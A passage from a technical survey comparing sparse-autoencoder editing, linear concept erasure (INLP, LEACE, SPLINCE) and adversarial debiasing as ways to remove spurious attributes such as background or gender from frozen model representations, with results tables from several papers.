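Much of the research on unintended signals in images uses Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and placing them on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, water or land, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. The other 5% are counterexamples, which the ambiguous biographies lack.

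Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested whether a developer who knows about the background shortcut can delete it from a frozen representation. They took vectors from three pretrained image models and measured how much each coordinate depends on the bird's pixels and how much on the background's. They then trained linear probes on only the coordinates that depend most on the bird.

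This worked to some extent for two of the models, ResNet-50 and RegNetY. For the third, DINOv2, keeping the best 100 of its 768 coordinates lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 79.8%, and keeping 700 made no difference. This is probably because each DINOv2 coordinate mixes information about the bird and the background. Linear probes could still predict both well from the full vectors, so the researchers looked for a linear transformation that would separate them.

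Their solution was a linear autoencoder that splits a vector $\mathbf{z}$ into a part $\mathbf{z}_y$ for the bird, a part $\mathbf{z}_c$ for the background and a part $\mathbf{z}_n$ for everything else. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(\hat{y}, y) + \text{CE}(\hat{c}, c) + 10\,\lVert \hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z} \rVert + 50\,\text{HSIC}(\mathbf{z}_y, \mathbf{z}_c).$$

The two cross-entropy terms make the bird type $y$ predictable from $\mathbf{z}_y$ and the background $c$ predictable from $\mathbf{z}_c$. The third term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the last discourages overlap between the two parts by penalising their statistical dependence, measured by HSIC. Because bird and background are correlated in the training data, the HSIC term would penalise even a perfect separation, so the researchers repeated images from the rare groups until all four groups were the same size.

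| Probe trained on | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 60.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| Coordinates that depend most on the bird | 67.7 | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | 78.7 | 87.4 | 93.5 |
| Bird part, reduced to 20 principal components | 81.7 | 90.4 | 94.0 |
| Full vector, balanced backgrounds | 82.9 | 94.1 | 94.6 |

The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent. The autoencoder comes close to the last row, but it needs a background label for every training image, whereas an SAE learns its features without such labels. A developer with those labels could rebalance the data and train an ordinary probe. Darbinyan and colleagues do not report a probe trained on the same repeated images, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder improves on rebalancing alone.

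### Muting features with 50 labels

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce shortcut learning using very few labels. They fine-tuned two older image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and trained an SAE on the vectors just before the classification layer. They ranked the SAE features by how strongly their activations correlated with the shortcut's presence, set the top 1% to zero, and passed the SAE's reconstruction to the unchanged classifier.

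Besides Waterbirds, the experiments used ISIC, a collection of skin images in which the task is to recognise malignant tumours. Coloured bandages appear in half of the benign images but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. The smallest experiment used 50 labelled images, 25 from each of two groups of the same class, such as benign tumours with and without bandages. Keeping the class constant is a good design because a feature for benign tumours cannot then be mistaken for a bandage feature. In ISIC, it also means the developer doesn't need to find images of malignant tumours with bandages, which are rare.

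| Task and network | Original | Muting, 50 labels | Muting, 100 labels | DFR, 100 labels | SUBG, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 45.6 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 59.0 |

These are again worst-group accuracies. DFR retrains the last layer on group-balanced data, and SUBG trains on samples of equal size from each group. Muting also raised average accuracy in all four cases, by 2 to 11 points with 50 labels.

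Muting's advantage depends on the network and on how scarce labels are. With AlexNet on Waterbirds, muting did worse than both alternatives at every label count. With AlexNet on ISIC, it fell behind once there were 100 labelled images per group, and at 200 per group it reached 58.9% against 66.1% for DFR. The test sets had only 100 images per group, so a single image changes a group's score by one percentage point.

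Ahsan and colleagues also found that accuracy stays on a plateau until they mute more than 70% of the features. They interpret this as a stable separation of shortcut and useful features, but it could also mean that most of the SAE's features contribute little to the classifier.

### Rescaling features of the text prompts

CLIP can classify images without task-specific training because it maps images and text into the same space. A developer writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and assigns each image to the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. The text embeddings play the same role as a probe's weights, so editing them changes what the classifier relies on without changing the images.

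Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, short for Sparse Embedding Modulation, edit the text side in five steps:

1. Train an SAE with 16,384 features on CLIP's embeddings of 8.5 million captions.
2. Give each feature $j$ a content score $S^c_j$ for the prompt, equal to the share of 328 neutral prompts on which the feature is less active.
3. Give it a bias score $S^b_j$, which is high if prompts about one group, such as "a photo of a man", activate the feature more than both the neutral prompts and the prompts about other groups do.
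4. Combine the scores into a multiplier, $M_j = (1 + S^c_j - S^b_j)^2$.
5. Replace the activation $h_j$ with $M_j h_j + (1 - M_j)\,m_j$, where $m_j$ is the feature's median activation on neutral prompts, and decode the result.

A gender feature that is irrelevant to the prompt has a multiplier near 0 and takes its neutral value. A feature that is relevant to the prompt and unrelated to gender can have a multiplier of up to 4. If the prompt is "a photo of a female nurse", a feature for women scores high on both relevance and gender, so its multiplier is about 1 and the method correctly keeps it.

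The formula works less well for strong stereotypes, however. If "a photo of a nurse" activates the feature for women more than almost any neutral prompt does, the multiplier is again about 1 and the feature stays nearly unchanged. Gender then loses influence only because the method amplifies the other features. This amplification matters a great deal on Waterbirds, where removing the content score from the multiplier lowered worst-group accuracy from 43.3% to 8.1% with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 71.1% to 75.0% with the same version.

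SEM has three versions. One uses only the bias prompts, one uses only a language model's paraphrases of the class prompt, and the full version uses both. Without bias prompts, the multiplier is the square of the content score.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 25.0 | 39.6 | 39.4 | 49.9 |
| SEM, paraphrases only | 49.6 | 52.3 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
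| SEM, bias prompts only | 43.0 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| SEM, both | 54.5 | 68.4 | 52.5 | 54.1 |
| Orth-Proj | 28.8 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 40.1 |
| Orth-Cali | 37.1 | 48.2 | 70.4 | 55.4 |
| PRISM | 60.3 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 67.2 |

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for four CLIP models. Orth-Proj removes the directions of the bias prompts from CLIP's embeddings without an SAE, and Orth-Cali adjusts this projection so that prompts differing only in the unwanted attribute have similar embeddings. All versions of SEM beat Orth-Proj, but Orth-Cali beats them by a wide margin on ResNet-50. PRISM, which trains a new projection for every task and bias, beats the full version of SEM on three of the four CLIP models.

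The full version lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by two to three points with the ViT models and raised it by three to seven points with the ResNets. When the task was recognising blond hair in CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.2% to 71.8% with ViT-B/16 and from 78.0% to 82.0% with ViT-L/14. The paraphrase-only variant reduced the ViT-L/14 classifier's average accuracy on the same task from 86.9% to 79.1% and its worst-group accuracy from 78.0% to 74.4%.

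Some of the benefit may come from the paraphrases rather than the SAE. Guimard and colleagues tried taking the median of the paraphrases' CLIP embeddings without an SAE. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/16, this reached 56.3%, compared with 49.8% for the paraphrase-only SEM. With ViT-L/14, it reached only 40.0%, compared with 52.3% for the same version of SEM, so the SAE does help in some settings.

The same researchers measured how well the SAE separates gender from profession. They trained a probe to predict profession from prompts in which every profession appears equally often with each gender, then tried to predict gender from that probe's outputs alone. They predicted gender correctly 85–92% of the time with CLIP's own embeddings and 75–80% of the time with SAE features, where chance is 50%. SAE features reduce the overlap, but the outputs of a profession classifier built on them still contain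 a lot of information about gender.

### Removing a subspace from selected images

Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, edit the image embeddings instead. Their method, DIAL, needs the names of the unwanted attributes but no labelled images:

1. Classify all images with unedited CLIP and treat the predictions as provisional labels.
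2. Flag an image as suspect if its embedding is closer to the centre of another class, or if most of its nearest neighbours have a different provisional label.
3. Use a prompt such as "a photo of a male" to sort the images by the unwanted attribute. Score each SAE feature by the difference in its mean activation between the two sets, multiplied by the cosine similarity between its direction and the prompt's embedding.
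4. Keep the highest-scoring features that together account for a chosen share of the total score, drop those that point away from the rest, and compute an orthonormal basis $\mathbf{Q}$ for the space their directions span.
5. Remove a fraction $\lambda$ of the part of each suspect image's SAE reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ that lies in this space:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \lambda\,\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^\top\hat{\mathbf{x}}.$$

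The researchers search for the settings that make the suspect images about equally similar to opposing prompts, such as "male" and "female". This needs no labels either, although the ranges they search differ between datasets.

The experiments used five datasets, including FMOW, which contains satellite images in 62 classes, and a COVID-19 dataset of chest X-rays. The two medical tasks used BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images.

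| Dataset and backbone | Unedited | DIAL | Best rival without extra information | TIE | DIAL's change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 78.1 | 82.6 | +1.3 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 | +5.7 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 52.8 | 60.3 | 71.4 | +3.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 68.7 | 64.2 | 78.8 | -1.1 |
| FMOW, ViT-L/14 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 20.2 | +0.1 |
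| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 42.2 | 68.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 | +0.5 |
| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 | 48.3 | 44.8 | 52.2 | -0.7 |

All columns except the last give worst-group accuracy. TIE shifts each image embedding along a direction derived from prompts, using a label for the unwanted attribute. DIAL has higher worst-group accuracy than TIE on CelebA and ISIC without such labels, but is 10 to 19 points lower on Waterbirds. Yalavarthi and colleagues suspect that a short prompt about "land" or "water" cannot capture the varied backgrounds in Waterbirds. The COVID-19 result is weak evidence because its two figures correspond to 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29, so the gain may be a single image.

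A variant called DIAL+ works even when the unwanted attributes are unknown. It finds features whose deletion changes a prediction and counts how often this happens for each feature among the suspect images. It matched DIAL on most datasets, but on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32 it reached only 42.3%, barely above unedited CLIP.

Much of the gain on Waterbirds comes from choosing which images to edit. With ViT-L/14, DIAL+ reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 51.6% when the same projection was applied to every image. Selective editing also limits what the result shows. Images that the filter does not flag keep all their background information, so the classifier may still use the background for them and happen to be right.

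DIAL's performance also depends heavily on the type of SAE. The main results use a Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of detail. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 68.7% with this SAE, but 56.0% and 41.5% with two other common types. On COVID-19, both of the other types did worse than no editing.

### Select-and-Project and its headline ratios

The usual way to edit an SAE feature is to zero its activation. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, for instance, describes zeroing features that are more active on images with the shortcut. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, question this practice. Zeroing feature $i$ subtracts its decoder direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, which the SAE uses to rebuild the vector. The SAE also has an encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ for each feature, which it uses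 to detect the feature. Before any threshold, the detector's output is $z_i = \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i$. Select-and-Project removes gender along encoder directions:

1. Compute $z_i$ for every feature on a reference set of images with gender labels.
2. Rank the features by how far apart the distributions of $z_i$ for men and women are, and keep the top 16.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts gender from these 16 values, and use its coefficients $a_i$ to combine the encoder directions into one, $\mathbf{u} = \sum_i a_i\mathbf{e}_i$.
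4. Make every image embedding perpendicular to this direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{u}.$$

The third step protects useful information. Bărbălau and colleagues argue that the features represent mixtures such as "human and male" or "human and female". Coefficients of opposite sign cancel the shared human part, which includes hair and eyes, and leave the difference between the sexes.

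The fairness test retrieved the 500 images closest to a text query and used the KL divergence to compare their shares of men and women with those in the whole collection. The divergence is zero when the shares match. If an evenly split collection returned 70% men, the divergence would be between 0.08 and 0.09. A second test measured how well the edited embeddings predicted hair colour in the group where they did worst, using the AUC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

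| Features chosen by | Removal | KL divergence | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Linear probe | Zeroing | 0.260 | 0.521 |
| Distance between distributions | Zeroing | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Distance between distributions | 16 decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Distance between distributions | 16 encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Distance between distributions | One combined decoder direction | 0.099 | 0.752 |
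| Distance between distributions | One combined encoder direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |

The last row is Select-and-Project. All results are for CelebA with CLIP ViT-B/16.

Bărbălau and colleagues claim that their method, Select-and-Project, is up to 3.2 times as fair as conventional SAE editing. The ratio comes from KL divergences on CelebA, which were 0.260 for zeroing and 0.079 for Select-and-Project. This version of zeroing, which chose its features with a linear probe, made retrieval less fair than unedited CLIP, and its results varied widely between test splits. When zeroing uses the same feature selection as Select-and-Project, its divergence falls to 0.061, making it fairer than Select-and-Project, but it ruins hair-colour prediction. The advantage of Select-and-Project on CelebA is therefore that it preserves task performance.

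KL divergence also exaggerates differences because it grows roughly with the square of the imbalance. If the collection were evenly split by gender, values of 0.260, 0.114 and 0.079 would mean that one gender made up roughly 83%, 73% and 70% of the retrieved images. CelebA is not evenly split, so these percentages only indicate the scale.

The paper's other claim, an improvement of up to 1.8 times on earlier test-time debiasing, is for Select-and-Project combined with BendVLM, which adjusts each text query using labelled images. On CelebA, BendVLM alone has a divergence of 0.0186, and adding Select-and-Project lowers it to 0.0101. Select-and-Project alone has more than four times the divergence of BendVLM and also does worse than Orth-Proj (0.071) and Orth-Cali (0.059).

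On FairFace, a more balanced collection of faces, the corresponding ratios are about 1.2 for both claims. Select-and-Project alone clearly beats Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali there, with a divergence of 0.048 compared with 0.340 and 0.426. However, FairFace has no labelled task for measuring lost accuracy.

### Encoder or decoder directions

The most direct evidence for using encoder directions comes from Bărbălau and colleagues' own comparisons. On CelebA, projecting out encoder directions gave fairer retrieval than projecting out decoder directions in four of six pairings, but projecting out decoder directions preserved hair-colour prediction slightly better in five of the six. On FairFace, encoder directions again gave fairer retrieval, with a divergence of 0.042 compared with 0.105 for decoder directions. Yalavarthi and colleagues found that projecting out decoder directions works better than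 zeroing activations, but they did not test encoder directions.

Bărbălau and colleagues justify their choice by comparing encoder directions to the weights of a linear classifier that detects a concept. The 2022 paper *Navigating Neural Space* gives a reason to doubt this argument. It found that such weights predict well whether a concept is present but model the direction of its signal poorly, and that estimating this direction separately worked better for correcting shortcuts.

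A detector has to ignore other signals, so its direction can differ from that of the signal it detects. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, a 2026 theoretical analysis, a feature's ideal encoder direction has a dot product of 1 with its own decoder direction and 0 with the decoder directions of the other active features. A feature's encoder and decoder directions must therefore differ when its decoder direction overlaps with those of other active features.

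In the constructed example from the earlier sections, the profession direction is $\mathbf{d}_n = (1, 0)$ and the gender direction is $\mathbf{d}_g = (0.6, 0.8)$. An SAE that has learned both perfectly has $\mathbf{d}_g$ as its decoder direction for gender, but its encoder direction for gender is $(0, 1.25)$, which responds to gender and ignores profession.

| Edit | Male nurse | Female nurse | Female professor |
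|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Zero the gender feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Project out the decoder direction | (0.64, -0.48) | (0.64, -0.48) | (0, 0) |
| Project out the encoder direction | (1, 0) | (1.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) |

Zeroing the feature and projecting out the decoder direction both give male and female nurses identical representations. Projecting out the encoder direction stops the SAE from detecting gender but leaves the part of the gender signal that overlaps with profession, so a female professor still looks 60% like a male nurse.

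Projecting out an SAE's encoder direction can also work better than projecting out its decoder direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs an SAE that reconstructs a single direction $\mathbf{v}$ without error, using pairs of decoder directions tilted to either side of it. The tilts cancel in the sum, so training would not correct them, and every encoder direction stays parallel to $\mathbf{v}$. Projecting out the encoder direction removes exactly the signal, whereas projecting out one tilted decoder direction leaves some of the signal, and projecting out both also removes an unrelated direction.

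The better choice therefore depends on why the encoder and decoder directions differ, and real SAEs may have both problems. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) found little visible structure in an SAE's encoder weights and concluded that the decoder carries the representation, which favours using the decoder direction. The choice makes no difference for an SAE whose encoder and decoder share the same directions, such as the one Wu and colleagues trained.

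The design of the comparison by Bărbălau and colleagues may also favour encoder directions. They ranked the features by the encoder's outputs and took the coefficients for combining directions from a classifier fitted to those outputs, so the coefficients may not suit the decoder. A fairer comparison would choose features and coefficients separately for the encoder and the decoder, then train a new probe on the edited embeddings to see how well it can recover gender.

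## Comparison with probe-based erasure and adversarial debiasing

A developer who has labels for an unwanted attribute can remove it from a frozen representation without an SAE. Concept erasure edits the vectors so that a probe can no longer predict the attribute. Adversarial debiasing trains a network to produce vectors with that property. Both approaches are older than SAE editing, and some erasure methods take only seconds to run. However, they need labelled data in which the unwanted attribute and the task label are not perfectly correlated, and the ambiguous biographies contain no such data.

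### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts with a linear probe that predicts gender. If the probe has weights $\mathbf{u}$, the method removes the part of every vector that lies along them:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{u}.$$

The edited vectors are perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$, so this probe now gives every biography the same score. A new probe may still predict gender from other directions. One therefore trains another probe on the edited vectors, projects out its weights too, and repeats this until new probes do no better than guessing.

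This procedure has the same weakness as projecting out an SAE's encoder direction, because it removes the direction that detects gender rather than the one in which gender changes the vector. In the constructed example, with $\mathbf{d}_n = (1, 0)$ for profession and $\mathbf{d}_g = (0.6, 0.8)$ for gender, the best gender probe for balanced data has the same direction as the encoder. Projecting it out leaves only the first coordinate, on which women still average 1.1 and men 0.5. A second round removes this coordinate too, which erases profession along with gender.

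Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the damage is rarely total, but it can be large. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used INLP to remove information about parts of speech from BERT, an early language model from Google. It distinguished 18 parts of speech, and each round of INLP removed 18 directions. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The method introduced in the paper removed all the linear information by deleting 17 dimensions.

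### LEACE

That method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), replaces the repeated rounds with one formula. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the average vector, $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ the covariance matrix of its coordinates, and $\mathbf{c}$ the list of each coordinate's covariance with gender. LEACE maps $\mathbf{x}$ to

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{W}^{+}\mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}), \qquad \mathbf{W} = (\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{1/2})^{+}.$$

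The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ whitens the data, rescaling them to have the same variance in every direction. $\mathbf{P}$ then picks out the part along $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{c}$, the direction associated with gender, and $\mathbf{W}^{+}$ undoes the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector.

For a binary attribute and an invertible $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$, the formula reduces to

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{c}}\,\mathbf{c}, \qquad \mathbf{u} = \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{c}.$$

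Here $\mathbf{u}$ is proportional to the weights of a linear regression that predicts gender, and $\mathbf{c}$ points from the men's average vector to the women's. LEACE detects gender along $\mathbf{u}$ and subtracts it along $\mathbf{c}$. Zeroing an SAE feature works similarly, detecting the feature along its encoder direction and subtracting it along its decoder direction. LEACE calculates its two directions from gender labels, whereas an SAE learns its directions without labels.

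After this edit, men and women have the same average vector, so any linear score has the same average for both. Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear classifier then cannot predict gender with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that a group's average loss is at least as high as the loss at its average score when the loss is convex. Since both groups have the same average score, giving everyone that score does at least as well. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that this guarantee requires equal averages. Among all linear edits that achieve it, with or without an added constant, LEACE changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

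On biographies represented by BERT's last layer, logistic regression could predict gender only at chance level after LEACE. INLP did not achieve this.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Two groups can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every man, -1 for half of the women and 1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing about gender from it. But a nonlinear probe that checks whether the value is 0 predicts gender perfectly. Even the rule "above 0.5 means a woman" would be right 75% of the time if there were as many men as women. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

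He, Li and colleagues (2026) found such residues in practice in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They applied LEACE to celebrity photographs represented by four pretrained image models, using 85 task-attribute pairs. On new images, linear probes predicted the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, close to chance (0.5), while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The linear probes were slightly above chance because LEACE's guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser. On new images, the average representations with and without the attribute still differ slightly, and this difference shrinks as the number of fitting examples grows relative to the number of dimensions.

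Some erasers also use each example's true attribute label during the edit, which can make the attribute easier to recover. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for 70% of women and 30% of men, and 0 for everyone else. The best guess of gender from this coordinate is right 70% of the time. Subtracting each group's average gives men the values -0.3 or 0.7 and women the values -0.7 or 0.3. The averages now match, but every value reveals the person's gender. EleutherAI's *oracle leace*, written by LEACE's developers, warns that their label-using variant can increase the information available to nonlinear probes.

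The guarantee also applies only to men and women across all professions together, not within each profession. In Belrose and colleagues' biographies experiment, LEACE reduced the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. This undid about two-thirds of the improvement, even though linear probes still could not recover gender.

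*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports a similar pattern on all 28 occupations. LEACE lowered the gap from 14.2 to 12.1 points with the original classifier, and to 13.1 points after retraining. The paper also introduces an eraser, now usually called SPLINCE, that removes the covariance with gender but preserves the covariance with profession. After retraining, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of LEACE. In theory, this is expected. For a binary attribute, both methods delete the same direction and differ only in how they arrange the remaining information, so an unregularised linear classifier makes the same predictions after retraining on either version.

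### When gender and profession coincide

In the ambiguous biographies, the gender label $g$ equals the profession label $y$ for everyone. Their covariances with the representation are therefore equal:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{x}, g) = \operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{x}, y).$$

Coding men as 1 and women as 0 changes the sign but not the direction. LEACE makes the covariance with $g$ zero, which makes the covariance with $y$ zero too. Its guarantee for gender therefore also applies to profession, and no linear classifier trained on the edited biographies can predict profession better than a constant guess. On the balanced set, a constant guess has 50% accuracy overall and zero accuracy on its worst group.

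Other erasure methods have the same problem, because the gender and profession labels coincide in these data. INLP would begin by training a gender probe, which would also be a profession probe. SPLINCE would have to reduce a covariance to zero and preserve it at the same time. A perfect nonlinear eraser would make the vectors independent of gender, and therefore of profession. No algorithm that uses only these labels can remove gender and keep profession.

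A milder version of the conflict remains when the correlation is imperfect. Let $\beta$ be the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are nurses. Suppose a linear classifier scores nurses $d$ higher than professors of the same gender. For men and women to have the same average score, as LEACE requires, women must score $\beta d$ lower than men in the same profession. He and colleagues prove more generally that whenever $\beta$ is not zero, a linear score that is useful for the task must still carry information about gender among people with the same profession.

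If $d = 1$ and 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, then $\beta = 0.8$. With the score of male professors set to 0, male nurses score 1, female professors score -0.8 and female nurses score 0.2. Erasing gender has reversed the original bias, and a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 would label the female nurses as professors. When $\beta = 1$, as in the ambiguous set, female nurses score the same as male professors.

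He and colleagues measured this effect on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The lung was collapsed in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without, so $\beta$ was about 0.77.

| Measurement (AUC) | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
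| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE badly damaged the linear diagnosis probe, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones, as the formula predicts. LEACE also failed to hide the tube. The neural network lost little accuracy on the diagnosis because it could still use information that LEACE had hidden only from linear probes.

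He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which removes differences between images with and without a tube only among patients with the same diagnosis, so the tube can still be predicted from the diagnosis. On the X-rays, it avoided about three-quarters of the linear probe's loss without making the tube noticeably easier for the best probe to detect. On the celebrity photographs, where most attributes are only weakly associated, its advantage in task accuracy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

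Task-conditional LEACE cannot help with the ambiguous biographies. All the nurses there are women and all the professors are men, so neither profession contains a gender difference to remove, and the method would leave the vectors unchanged. Ordinary LEACE, by contrast, removes everything a linear classifier could use.

### Gender labels from other data

Marks and colleagues classify concept erasure as a method that needs disambiguating labels. Erasure needs data in which gender and profession are not perfectly correlated, but these data require only gender labels. A developer could fit LEACE on other biographies with known gender, apply it to the ambiguous biographies, and then train the profession classifier on their existing labels.

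In the constructed example, this works perfectly if men and women in the other data are equally likely to be nurses:

| Eraser | Male professor | Female nurse | Male nurse | Female professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (1.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| LEACE fitted on the ambiguous set | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| LEACE fitted on other, balanced data | (0.3, 0.4) | (1.3, 0.4) | (1.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) |

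Fitting on the ambiguous set leaves the two missing groups unchanged but makes the two training groups identical, so a probe has nothing to learn from. Fitting on the other data gives all nurses one vector and all professors another, so a probe trained on the ambiguous labels classifies all four groups correctly.

If nursing and gender are correlated in the other data, LEACE also removes some profession information. The direction it subtracts is proportional to

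$$\mathbf{d}_g + \beta\,\mathbf{d}_n,$$

where $\beta$ is now the association between nursing and gender in those data. The merged SAE feature discussed earlier has a similar mixture of directions, because both come from a difference between group averages. A broad sample of occupations would help, since nurses would make up only a small share of the women.

The guarantee cannot carry over to the ambiguous biographies, because profession alone still predicts gender there. The developer has to assume that the model represents gender the same way in both datasets. This is plausible for other biographies but less so for, say, dialogue from novels.

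Wu and colleagues object that any probe-based approach requires labelled examples of every signal a classifier might misuse, which are expensive to collect. The cost is modest for a single known attribute such as gender, but would be prohibitive for thousands of irrelevant features.

### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing sets two networks against each other. An encoder $e$ turns the input into a new representation, from which a classifier $h$ predicts the profession and an adversary $a$ predicts gender. With $\ell$ as the loss, the objective is

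$$\min_{e,\,h}\ \max_{a}\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(e(\mathbf{x})), y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a(e(\mathbf{x})), g)\big].$$

Training alternates between teaching the adversary to predict gender from the current representation and updating the encoder and classifier to keep profession predictable while making the adversary's predictions worse. The developer chooses the weight $\lambda$ based on how much accuracy they are willing to give up. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2016) is an early example.

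Most early systems trained the whole encoder. When the base model is frozen, adversarial training cannot change its vectors, so the developer has to add something trainable, such as a small network between the frozen vector and the classifier. This added network is then the encoder $e$ in the formula. It can only filter the information in the base model's vectors, but training it takes much less compute than training the base model.

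On the ambiguous biographies, the objective breaks down. If the classifier and the adversary have the same architecture, the best version of each has the same loss $L(e)$, because they predict the same labels from the same representation. The objective becomes

$$(1 - \lambda)\,L(e).$$

No value of $\lambda$ makes the encoder favor information about profession over information about gender. It keeps whatever predicts the labels, including gender, when $\lambda$ is below 1, and destroys information about both when $\lambda$ is above 1.

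Even with suitable data, a failing adversary is weak evidence that the attribute is gone from the representation. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers until the adversary did no better than chance at predicting the writers' demographic attributes. They then trained a new classifier on the finished representations, and it predicted the attributes well above chance. They concluded that developers should not rely on adversarial training to make a representation free of sensitive information.

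For example, suppose the encoder outputs 1 for women and -1 for men. Once the adversary has learned that positive numbers mean women, the encoder can swap the signs, and the adversary is wrong about everyone. When the adversary learns the new rule, the encoder swaps the signs again. The adversary may look no better than chance over many rounds, although a new probe trained on the final outputs would be right every time. An adversary can also fail because it is too small or its training stopped too early.

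Later work made the adversarial game easier to solve by restricting both the adversary and the encoder. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes one such method, RLACE, in which the adversary is a linear predictor and the encoder is a linear transformation of limited rank. In Belrose and colleagues' test on BERT, RLACE brought gender prediction close to chance but took about 100 times as long as LEACE. LEACE's formula has therefore made the game largely unnecessary when the adversary is linear.

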